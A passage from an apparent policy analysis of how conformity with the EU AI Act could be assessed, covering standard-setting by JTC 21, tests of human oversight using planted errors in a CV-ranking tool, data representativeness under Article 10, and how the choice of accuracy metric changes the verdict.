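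Even so, a standard that fixed the method would remove more discretion than one that fixed the threshold. Of the 64 possible audits of the CV tool, fixing both the measure and the amount of evidence would leave 16, while fixing only the threshold would leave 32. A threshold also means very little without a measure, because a provider could meet an 80% minimum by planting mistakes so obvious that nobody would miss them.

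There is also a good argument for waiting to set a threshold. Nobody has comparable figures yet on how often recruiters catch a ranking tool's mistakes, so any number JTC 21 chose today would be close to a guess. It might also be hard to loosen later, because criterion 1.2.25 says a revised standard should reduce risk at least as much as its predecessor unless there is an acceptable justification. That protects the public against a gradual weakening of standards, but it also gives cautious drafters a reason to set a low threshold at first. After a few hundred providers had reported results from the same test, an authority could choose a threshold with some idea of what is achievable, but until then providers would still be choosing their own.

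Two other criteria limit what even a well-designed standard can require. Under criterion 1.2.19, it should not specify whether the provider, its customer or an independent body carries out a test. JTC 21 could therefore describe the test with planted rankings in detail but could not require an outsider to run it. Under criterion 1.2.18, a standard should preferably set requirements for a product's design and properties rather than for a company's competence or resources. This works better for surface temperature than for oversight, which depends on whether recruiters have the time and training to do it.

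The Commission has already found problems with the drafts. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed them all against the checklist, and one of the main problems was how detailed the technical requirements were. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for Article 17, because that standard uses a different concept of risk. adamleonsmith says that letting a provider pick from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, counts as a forbidden arbitrary choice.

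### Who writes the standards, and who can watch?

If JTC 21 does decide what is acceptable, its membership matters. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns on corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting and that the public could not find out who the experts worked for.

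The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The figure comes from a JTC 21 task group's March 2025 questionnaire, because the Commission has no official statistics and the membership list leaves out affiliations. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because industry would still be by far the largest group if it supplied 45% of the experts and each of the other four groups supplied less than 15%. An independent expert may also be a consultant with clients in the industry, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to name their clients. The headcount also doesn't show which experts have time to write the text.

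Other evidence counts against the claim that industry has captured the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. All three receive modest EU funding for their work on standards. ANEC gets about €1.37 million a year for all the subjects it covers, including AI. The Commission also reasonably argues that companies which build AI systems have knowledge the drafters need. If it applied the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, those companies could not take part.

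In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a small drafting group of already active experts that would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would still make final comments on each draft before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the members would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

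Delay also had drawbacks, since providers without a standard have to interpret the Act on their own. But the shortcut weakens the enquiry where the standards are most contentious. Suppose a group that represents older job applicants comments that a test should report results for older applicants separately. Even if everyone on JTC 21 agreed, the first version could go to the Commission without the change, and providers could rely on that version once the Commission had cited it.

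The public also has limited access to the drafting. Working documents stay within the bodies involved, and the code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who said what. A reader from outside the process commented on adamleonsmith's post about the draft of EN 18286 to ask where to read the draft.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose harmonised standards on request. The case concerned standards that the Commission had already cited. The Commission considers drafts, agendas and minutes different, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited and because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman points out that the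 Court took no position on documents from the drafting process.

An auditor might learn from the published standard that a test needs 200 planted rankings, but only the minutes would show whether the experts chose 200 for statistical reasons or because companies refused to pay for 500.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records her conclusion that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She still suggested ways to make the process more open, which the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made public two days later. The Commission does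 not have to follow these suggestions, but it has an opportunity to do so because it has proposed a new law to replace the 2012 regulation on standardisation, as Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

### If the standards fall short

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies decline a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not fit the request or do too little for fundamental rights. Providers that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity. Those that don't must justify that their own solution is at least equivalent. Common specifications therefore put more pressure on providers than harmonised standards, which providers may ignore without that justification.

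In February 2026 the Commission was not planning to write common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21 and said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The high-risk duties were later postponed to December 2027, which has made the decision less urgent.

Common specifications would answer part of the legitimacy objection, because the Commission is a public institution and member states' representatives vote on these measures. But they would lose some of the practical knowledge that makes standards useful, which comes from the people who build and test the systems. The Commission could combine the two approaches by leaving the test method to JTC 21 and setting the acceptable number of uncorrected mistakes itself.

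## What would show that human oversight is appropriate?

Until a harmonised standard covers human oversight, an assessor has to work from the text of Article 14, whose later paragraphs describe what "effective" oversight involves. Article 26(2) also requires the deployer, such as the employer that buys the CV-sorting tool, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

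An assessor could check a control or run a test for each of these phrases. The examples below are for the CV tool.

| Phrase | A control that could satisfy it | A test that could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| "Effectively overseen", 14(1) | A written procedure names who reviews rankings and when | Plant wrong rankings, then count how many recruiters correct and how many right ones they overturn |
| Measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", 14(3) | A risk assessment assigns stronger measures to riskier uses | Run the same errors through a low-risk and a high-risk use, and compare the harm that remains |
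| "Properly understand" capacities and limitations, 14(4)(a) | Training records, and a manual that lists known weaknesses | Ask recruiters to predict which of 40 new CVs the tool will misrank |
| "Remain aware" of automation bias, 14(4)(b) | A warning on the screen | Have recruiters judge CVs alone and later with wrong advice, then count the correct judgements they abandon |
| "Correctly interpret" the output, 14(4)(c) | An explanation of the score in the manual | Ask recruiters what a given score means for a given applicant |
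| "Disregard, override or reverse" the output, 14(4)(d) | An override button, and written permission to use it | Override 20 rankings and check that each change reaches the final shortlist |
| "Stop" the system safely, 14(4)(e) | A documented stop procedure | Order a halt without notice, and check that no rejection emails go out afterwards |
| "Necessary competence, training and authority" and support, 26(2) | Certificates, job descriptions and a staffing plan | Compare how many errors recruiters catch on normal and busy days |

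The abilities listed in Article 14(4) are required only "as appropriate and proportionate". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a provider need not implement every measure fully in every system. It also criticises the list for mixing concrete items, like the stop button, with open ones, like understanding a system's limitations. The concrete items are easier to check, so there is reason to be suspicious of an audit that consists mostly of them.

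"Remain aware" is an odd requirement because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the awareness requirement as a duty to put a notice in the manual. They reject that reading because paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider can't know whether its oversight is effective if it never checks whether the notice changed anything.

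Proving that automation bias occurred is also difficult. A recruiter who accepts one wrong ranking may have been tired or may have honestly agreed with it, so an assessor needs many decisions and ideally an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that courts will mostly rely on expert witnesses instead, who could look at the timestamps in the system's records. For example, timestamps could show that a recruiter approved 200 rankings in ten minutes, which is too fast to have read the CVs.

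The law also divides responsibility in a way that doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, and all of these affect the bias. Article 14 mentions it only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that Article 26(2) obliges deployers to deal with it too, as far as they control its causes. But the provider has to assess the tool before selling it, so it will have to test with one group of recruiters without knowing whether the next employer's are similar.

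Article 14(5) contains one precise rule. For certain biometric systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. An auditor can easily check that there were two reviewers, but the second may add little if each relies on the other. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports this risk in the oversight of a hiring system with two formally designated overseers.

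### Seven controls and no tests

Seven of the 66 checks in the mapping by Buscemi and colleagues concern human agency and oversight, and all seven are controls:

- An operator can take control of the system at any time.
- Operators are able to supervise the system and intervene when necessary.
- The organisation has defined and documented how it oversees its use of AI.
- Users receive clear information about the AI and can give or withhold consent.
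- The system adapts to preferences that users set.
- Users can switch AI functions on or off.
- Tamper-evident logs record the system's actions and decisions.

An employer could pass all seven checks even if its recruiters accept every ranking the CV tool produces. The checks don't test whether recruiters notice mistakes, know the tool's weaknesses or resist automation bias, although Article 14(4) covers all three. The checks on consent, preferences and switching functions off protect the user's autonomy, but an applicant who agrees to automated ranking still needs a recruiter who notices when it goes wrong.

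The check on whether operators are "able to supervise" comes closest to a test, and an ambitious auditor could run it as one. It is classified as a control, though, so an interview and a look at the procedures would also be enough. Similarly, the check on logs only requires that they exist, but an auditor who reads them can find out how long recruiters spend on each applicant and how often they disagree with the tool.

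Controls are still worth checking first, because the checks take little effort and there is little point in testing whether recruiters would know when to press an override button that doesn't work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes checklists and experiments as two ends of a range. Checklists are efficient but may lead an assessor to assume that oversight works. Experiments can show whether it works, but they need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not hold in another workplace or after a software update.

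The paper suggests adding an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear enough result, but a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong, as it would for the CV tool. It would be better to decide based on the size of the risk. The paper also warns that without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one, so an auditor should write down the criterion before seeing the results.

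### What "meaningful" involvement means in data protection law

Auditors can start with existing data protection law. Cornelia Kutterer, an AI researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that companies take cues from the GDPR. Article 22 gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Companies that wanted to stay outside Article 22 therefore had to show that a human was involved, and regulators had to explain how much involvement was enough.

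In guidance finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities required human involvement to be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An auditor can use documents to check the reviewer's authority and competence, but not whether the reviewer considered the data, which requires evidence of the reviewer's behaviour.

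In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber argued that its staff reviewed suspected fraud before the company deactivated a driver's account. The court found this review little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. It also ordered Ola to explain how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers.

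The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA only supplies a score, and banks decide whether to grant loans. The Court held that the score itself can be an automated decision if the bank's decision depends heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this can be true even if the person responsible at the bank has real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could comply with Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

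Both courts looked at how much influence people had in practice. An auditor could do the same by measuring how often recruiters depart from the tool's ranking. But that rate is ambiguous on its own, because if the tool is right 98% of the time, careful and careless recruiters will both agree with it about 98% of the time. To tell them apart, the auditor needs cases where the tool is known to be wrong.

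The two laws also differ in that Article 22 concerns whether a human really made the decision, while Article 14 concerns whether oversight reduces the risk. A recruiter who reads every CV closely and then rejects the older applicants has been meaningfully involved but has made the outcome worse.

### Do overseers catch mistakes?

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) is the full report of an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that closely resembles the CV example. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that measured whether they repaid money lent to them. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models took gender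 and nationality into account, unlike the "fair" ones.

In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers assigned 460 professionals to work alone, 474 to work with the fair AI and 477 to work with the generic one. They paid each professional according to how well one of that person's chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI about equally, and neither very much. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Professionals who worked alone slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians.

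Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low reliance as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals often overrode the AI, which an auditor might see as active oversight, but the discriminatory AI still made their choices more discriminatory. The researchers had also warned people in the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. A provider might offer such a warning as evidence of compliance with Article 14(4), but it did not prevent the discrimination in this study.

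The experiment is limited evidence about real hiring because nobody got a job, the stakes were a few euros, and the researchers did not appoint the professionals as overseers or ask them to look for errors. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, which a deployer could at least provide.

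Other experiments measure automation bias directly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI, but the study also found an automation bias rate of about 7%, which counts cases where an expert had been right alone and then went along with a wrong AI estimate. Time pressure, applied to half of the images, didn't make these cases more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

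*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified something themselves, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to wrong advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The experiment didn't cover errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. These errors may matter more for a CV tool, since a recruiter might never open the CV of a good applicant whom the tool ranked 300th.

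The rates of 4% to 9% count only people who had a correct answer and gave it up. They leave out people who would have been wrong anyway, or who never formed an opinion because the ranking was already on the screen, so they don't show that overseers catch more than 90% of errors.

The effort needed to correct an AI also affects oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on an annotation task and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. If accepting a ranking takes one click but changing it means filling in a form, the provider has designed the tool to discourage corrections.

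Results from the general public may not carry over to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on AI that explains its output, and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Many of the other nine had recruited online workers, who had little reason to check the AI's advice carefully. An auditor should therefore test working recruiters on realistic job applications rather than rely on a published figure for how often people catch the AI's errors.

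### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, objects to the whole approach. Sterz and colleagues recount that he examined 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. The policies may therefore legitimise flawed systems. An employer that would never let software alone reject applicants might buy the CV tool because a recruiter signs off each decision. If the recruiter doesn't catch the tool's mistakes, the oversight requirement has helped bring a bad tool into use. Gaube and colleagues add that when something goes wrong, organisations can blame the overseer, who was responsible for preventing it but lacked the means.

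Green would instead make institutions responsible for showing that people can oversee a particular system before relying on them to do it. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, draws a similar conclusion about the AI Act, that nobody should rely on oversight if it fails to prevent harm in tests. An article in The Parliament Magazine also calls for mandatory tests. It describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. But it also gives examples of successful oversight, such as child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice.

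Sterz and colleagues reply that the mixed record is a reason to work out when oversight succeeds, and they propose four conditions. An overseer needs causal power, meaning their actions can change the outcome, and epistemic access, meaning they know enough about the situation to see what needs changing. They also need self-control, which a bored or exhausted person may lack, and fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk.

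The first three have rough equivalents in Article 14(4), but fitting intentions have almost none. This gap matters in hiring, for example. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must invite the best candidates and also prevent unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Productivity targets that reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly, which Gaube and colleagues mention, can have a similar effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overseers working under such a target have real authority only if overriding the AI does not harm their career. An auditor could check this by comparing the performance reviews of recruiters who override often with those of recruiters who rarely do.

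The four conditions help explain why oversight fails and what to repair, but they are less useful for deciding whether it is good enough. They require "sufficient" causal power and knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is sufficient. The conditions also leave Green's objection about evidence unanswered, because a system could meet all four on paper without anyone having shown that its overseers catch mistakes. Gaube and colleagues come closer to answering it, since they judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

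A failed oversight test should affect the rest of the assessment. Article 14(2) describes oversight as a way to reduce risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. If the provider assumes in its risk assessment that recruiters correct 90% of the tool's mistakes, but a test shows that they correct only 30%, seven times as many mistakes get through as the provider expected. The provider would have to improve the oversight, improve the tool or stop selling it for that use.

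### Sixty planted errors

Suppose a hiring tool has passed every control. It has an override button, a clear manual and a warning about automation bias, and all the recruiters have certificates. An auditor then creates 600 realistic applications, of which the tool ranks 540 correctly and 60 wrongly. The recruiters catch 42 of the 60 errors, or 70%.

As with the smaller test of 20 rankings, the auditor needs a 95% confidence interval around that score. If *p* is the share caught and *n* the number of errors planted, its limits are

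(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 42 out of 60, this gives an interval of about 57% to 80%. If many auditors repeated the test and each calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The table applies the strict and lenient rules described earlier, along with a middle rule that uses only the score.

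| Threshold | Pass only if the whole interval is above it | Pass if the score is above it | Fail only if the whole interval is below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 65% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 75% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 85% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

For any threshold between 57% and 80%, two auditors with the same data could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. At exactly 80%, the tool would pass under the most lenient rule by about 0.1 percentage points.

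The interval is also too narrow if the results are not independent. Suppose six recruiters each saw ten of the 60 errors. A careless recruiter will tend to miss several, so ten results from one person carry less information than ten from ten people. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one recruiter's results, the 60 results carry only about as much information as 32 independent ones (60 / (1 + 9 × 0.1)), and the interval widens to between 53% and 83%. An auditor can reduce this problem by testing more recruiters with fewer errors each.

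The average may also hide the effect of workload. Suppose the auditor planted half of the errors on quiet days and half on busy days, and the recruiters caught 26 of 30 on the quiet days (87%, with an interval from 70% to 95%) and 16 of 30 on the busy days (53%, with an interval from 36% to 70%). An auditor who compares the score with a 65% threshold would pass the tool on the quiet days and fail it on the busy ones. A provider allowed to choose the test conditions would therefore choose quiet days.

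The provider can act on this result because Article 14(3)(b) lets it identify measures for the deployer, here the employer, to put in place. Its instructions could state that one recruiter should review no more applications per day than a recruiter did on the quiet days of the test. An auditor could then pass the tool on that condition and check the employer's logs for compliance.

So far the example has ignored correct rankings that the recruiters overturned. Catching errors is what psychologists call a signal detection task, and Gaube and colleagues describe the monitoring of AI in these terms. A standard measure of how well a person tells wrong rankings from right ones, however often they object, is

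*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct rankings overturned),

where *z* here converts a share into the corresponding point on a normal curve. Recruiters who catch 70% of the errors and overturn 5% of the correct rankings (27 of 540) have a *d*′ of about 2.2. If they overturn 30%, it falls to about 1.0. Recruiters who overturn 70% of all rankings at random would also catch about 70% of the errors, but their *d*′ would be zero.

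The test also contains far more errors than normal work would. One ranking in ten was wrong, while a real tool might get one in fifty wrong. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with a system that usually works well, so recruiters may be less alert when errors are rare. A more realistic test would spread 60 errors over about 3,000 applications and take five times as long.

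Wrong overrides also matter more when the tool's errors are rare. Out of 10,000 real applications with a 2% error rate, the tool would misrank 200, and recruiters who catch 70% of these would correct 140. If they also overturned 5% of the 9,800 correct rankings, they would introduce 490 new mistakes. Some of these might be harmless, for example if a recruiter moves an applicant who would have got an interview anyway. But if every mistake counts the same, these recruiters do more good than harm only when they overturn fewer than about 1.4% of the correct rankings. The 5% limit suggested earlier for the CV tool would then be much too high.

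## What would show that data use is responsible and accuracy appropriate?

How many wrong overrides an employer can tolerate depends on how often the CV tool is wrong. The provider has to measure that error rate, and the measurement is only as reliable as the data used for it. Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Article 15 requires those systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy".

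### Lawful data and good data

To judge whether a company uses data "responsibly", an auditor has to answer both legal and statistical questions. The legal questions are where the data came from, for what purpose people provided them, and whether the company has consent or another legal basis for using them. The statistical questions are whether the data cover enough of the right people and contain few enough errors.

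A single grade for "responsible data use" would hide both data that doesn't suit the task and data collected without permission. One provider might have signed consent from 5,000 volunteers who all studied at the same university, which would be lawful but of little use for ranking bus drivers. Another might have an excellent sample because it copied a million CVs from a jobs website without permission.

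Data protection auditors already have checklists that cover both responsible data use and accuracy. *AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) contains one commissioned by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The checklist does not necessarily reflect the EDPB's official position. In the part on data management, an inspector looks for the legal grounds for using personal data at each stage of the system's life. The inspector also looks for evidence that someone verified that the sample size was "adequate" and that the final dataset represents the population the system is for.

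Galdon Clavell ties these questions to articles of the GDPR, which gives an authority a legal reason to ask about sample size as well as consent. But she sets no numerical thresholds, so two inspectors could complete the checklist and still disagree about whether a sample of 40 people is large enough.

Legal and statistical aims can also conflict. The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires companies to use no more personal data than they need, but estimating a small group's error rate reliably takes a lot of data about that group. Buscemi and colleagues expect providers that use personal data to meet Article 10 partly through familiar GDPR measures such as encryption, pseudonymisation and access controls. An auditor can confirm that all of these are in place without learning whether the dataset includes any older applicants.

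### Article 10, phrase by phrase

Article 10(2) requires data governance practices "appropriate for the intended purpose" and lists what they must cover, including the origin of the data, their preparation and any gaps. Auditors can turn most of this list into controls. One item needs more thought because it requires the provider to formulate its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. For example, the maker of the CV tool may have assumed that managers' past ratings measure ability, and an auditor can challenge that assumption once it is in writing. To test the practices themselves, the auditor could delete half the older applicants from a copy of the dataset and see whether the provider's staff notice.

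The data must also be "relevant". An auditor could have the provider remove one field, such as the applicant's postcode, retrain the tool and compare the results. If accuracy stays the same, the provider will struggle to justify the field. If accuracy falls, the postcode may be relevant only because it stands in for ethnicity.

Datasets must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Recital 67, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces, extends this to labels, such as a record that someone was a good hire. Suppose two experienced recruiters re-examine 500 labels and find 20 wrong, an error rate of 4%. A second annotator could reduce the rate to 1% for €20,000, so the auditor has to decide whether "possible" takes cost into account. The decision also affects the assessment of accuracy under Article 15, because a perfect tool would score only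 about 96% on a test in which 4% of the labels are wrong.

"Sufficiently representative" is the hardest phrase to test. The Act refers to the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and to the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. For the CV tool, these people could be past applicants or everyone who might apply. If an employer's adverts have put older people off, a dataset that matches past applicants will have too few older people to represent everyone who might apply. The Act also doesn't list which attributes to compare. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the law does not define "sufficiency", which leaves providers to judge it themselves until standards or guidelines arrive. A legal expert who scored compliance for *AIReg-Bench* (2025) remarked that Article 10 has "few brightline requirements".

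*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes the proof that the EU's aviation regulator expects to accept. The applicant specifies how often each operating condition should occur in the data, then uses a statistical goodness-of-fit test to check whether the data match those frequencies.

An auditor of the CV tool could copy this method, but would need to add a tolerance. Suppose 30% of applicants are older and the dataset has 27%. The usual test statistic is

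*z* = (0.27 − 0.30) / √(0.30 × 0.70 / *n*),

where *n* is the number of records and a value beyond ±1.96 counts as a mismatch. With 100 records *z* is about −0.7, so the dataset passes. With 10,000 records and the same 3-point gap, *z* is about −6.5 and the dataset fails. Without a tolerance of, say, 5 percentage points, the test would penalise providers for collecting more data.

The aviation study also compares one parameter at a time, which could miss a serious gap in applicant data. Half the people in a dataset might be women and half might be over 50, with no women over 50.

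Article 10(3) allows a provider to meet these requirements with a combination of datasets. This makes sense for training, since several narrow sources can add up to a broad one. But a provider could read it as permission to put every minority applicant in the training data and none in the test data, so an auditor should check the test set separately.

Finally, providers must examine their data for possible biases and take "appropriate" measures against them. According to *It's complicated* (2025), Article 10(2)(f) targets only the input data. A provider could meet that duty with balanced data and still train a tool that ranks older applicants lower. An auditor would have to pursue that bias under the Act's other articles.

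Auditors who do look at the tool's output can choose from several measures, and Galdon Clavell suggests starting with the difference and ratio between two groups' rates. If the tool shortlists 10% of younger applicants and 7% of older ones, the difference is 3 percentage points and the ratio is 0.7. For a more selective job with rates of 1% and 0.7%, the ratio is the same but the difference is only 0.3 points. A limit of 1 point on the difference would therefore fail the tool only for the less selective job, while a limit on the ratio would treat both jobs alike. New York City's bias audits use this kind of ratio.

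JTC 21 is working on two standards for these subjects. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a draft on datasets that defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. The other draft covers bias in both data and models, but only bias that the provider or deployer did not intend. Davenport, who leads the working group, showed an outline of the bias standard in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025), with the words "help welcomed" beside the section on measures.

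### Forty people from a minority group

Suppose the provider tests the CV tool on 2,000 applicants. An ethnic minority makes up 2% of all applicants and 2% of the sample, so the sample includes 40 people from this group. The tool misranks two of them, an error rate of 5%. The formula from the last section gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%, so the tool might misrank as few as one in 100 people in this group or as many as one in six.

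The sample is too small to measure how the tool treats the minority, even though it represents them in exactly the right proportion. A larger sample with the same 5% error rate would narrow the range of plausible values for the true rate.

| People tested from the group | Errors found | 95% interval for the true error rate | Total sample if the group is 2% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 1% to 17% | 2,000 |
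| 100 | 5 | 2% to 11% | 5,000 |
| 200 | 10 | 3% to 9% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 4% to 7% | 50,000 |

"Sufficiently representative" therefore needs a minimum group size, which the Act does not give. An auditor can calculate one from the error rate that the test has to rule out. If the measured error rate is 5%, the provider needs about 139 people from the group to rule out a true rate of 10%, and about 625 to rule out 7%. The auditor still has to justify the choice of 10% or 7%.

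To get 1,000 people from the minority without testing 50,000, a provider can recruit extra people from that group and give them less weight when it calculates the overall error rate. But such a test set would fail a goodness-of-fit test against the applicant population, so an auditor should check proportions and group sizes separately.

The provider also has to know who belongs to the group. Ethnicity is among the "special categories" of personal data that the GDPR protects most strictly. Article 10(5) of the AI Act used to let providers use such data to detect bias. Legislators removed it in July 2026, as the European Commission's *Article 10* page shows, and put the permission in a new Article 4a. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*, the processing must be "strictly necessary", and providers must be unable to detect bias effectively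 with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.

In 2025 Davenport said his group was not writing a standard for the earlier version because that version was a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and because the committee lacked both precedents and the knowledge to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

Two of the conditions could also obstruct an audit. Other parties are not allowed to access the data, which on a literal reading excludes an outside auditor, even though under Recital 68 notified bodies should have access to high-quality datasets. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so an auditor who arrives later cannot repeat the test. The auditor could get round the access problem by writing the test code, watching the provider run it and taking away only the totals. Recital 69 mentions technology that brings algorithms to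 the data instead of copying the data.

### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of predictions that are correct. The Act uses the word more broadly, for how well a system performs its intended task. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that determine whether that performance looks appropriate. Its example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from images of moles.

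A provider has to choose a metric. One app advertised "99.8% accuracy", but melanoma is so rare that software that never detected it could score about as well across the whole population. Plain accuracy also counts a missed cancer and a needless referral as equally bad. The provider could give missed cancers more weight to reflect their greater harm, but it would then have to choose the weight, and some ethicists reject trading a death against a health service's efficiency at any exchange rate.

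Several metrics may matter at once, so the provider also has to balance them. Recall is the share of melanomas that the software finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. A common way to combine them is the F-score,

*F* = (1 + *β*²) × precision × recall / (*β*² × precision + recall),

where a larger *β* gives recall more weight. The effect of *β* is not linear, which makes it hard for an auditor to see what priorities the score reflects. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think separate figures are more transparent, but the provider then needs a threshold for each.

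The result also depends on the test set. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in the training and test data. With many characteristics this takes a very large dataset, and the usual compromises can distort the proportions of combined groups such as Black women. Two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups make 30 combinations, so having 139 people in each would take 4,170 people. In melanoma data, one patient may also supply several images. If some are used for training and others for testing, the score may overstate how well the software will do with new patients.

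The provider then has to set the threshold. It could compare the software with a doctor, but would have to choose between an average doctor and the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that software which replaces dermatologists' yearly checks on high-risk patients should outperform dermatologists. A lower threshold might be enough for software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner. If the software does something nobody did before, the provider has no existing performance to compare it with.

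### How a change of metric reverses the verdict

Two hypothetical melanoma detectors show how much the metric matters. Each examines 10,000 moles, of which 100 are melanomas. Detector A flags moles more readily than detector B. The third row shows a program that never flags any.

| System | Melanomas found | Healthy moles flagged | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 90.1% | 95% | 8.8% |
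| B | 70 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 98.7% | 70% | 41.4% |
| No alarms | 0 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 99.0% | 0% | None |

An auditor who requires 95% accuracy would pass detector B and the useless program but fail detector A. An auditor who requires 90% recall would pass A and fail B. Both auditors could describe their criterion as an appropriate level of accuracy.

The F-score does not avoid the problem. With *β* = 1, A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.52. B still scores higher with *β* = 2, which people often describe as making recall twice as important as precision. A scores higher only when *β* reaches about 5, a value that few readers of a technical file could interpret.

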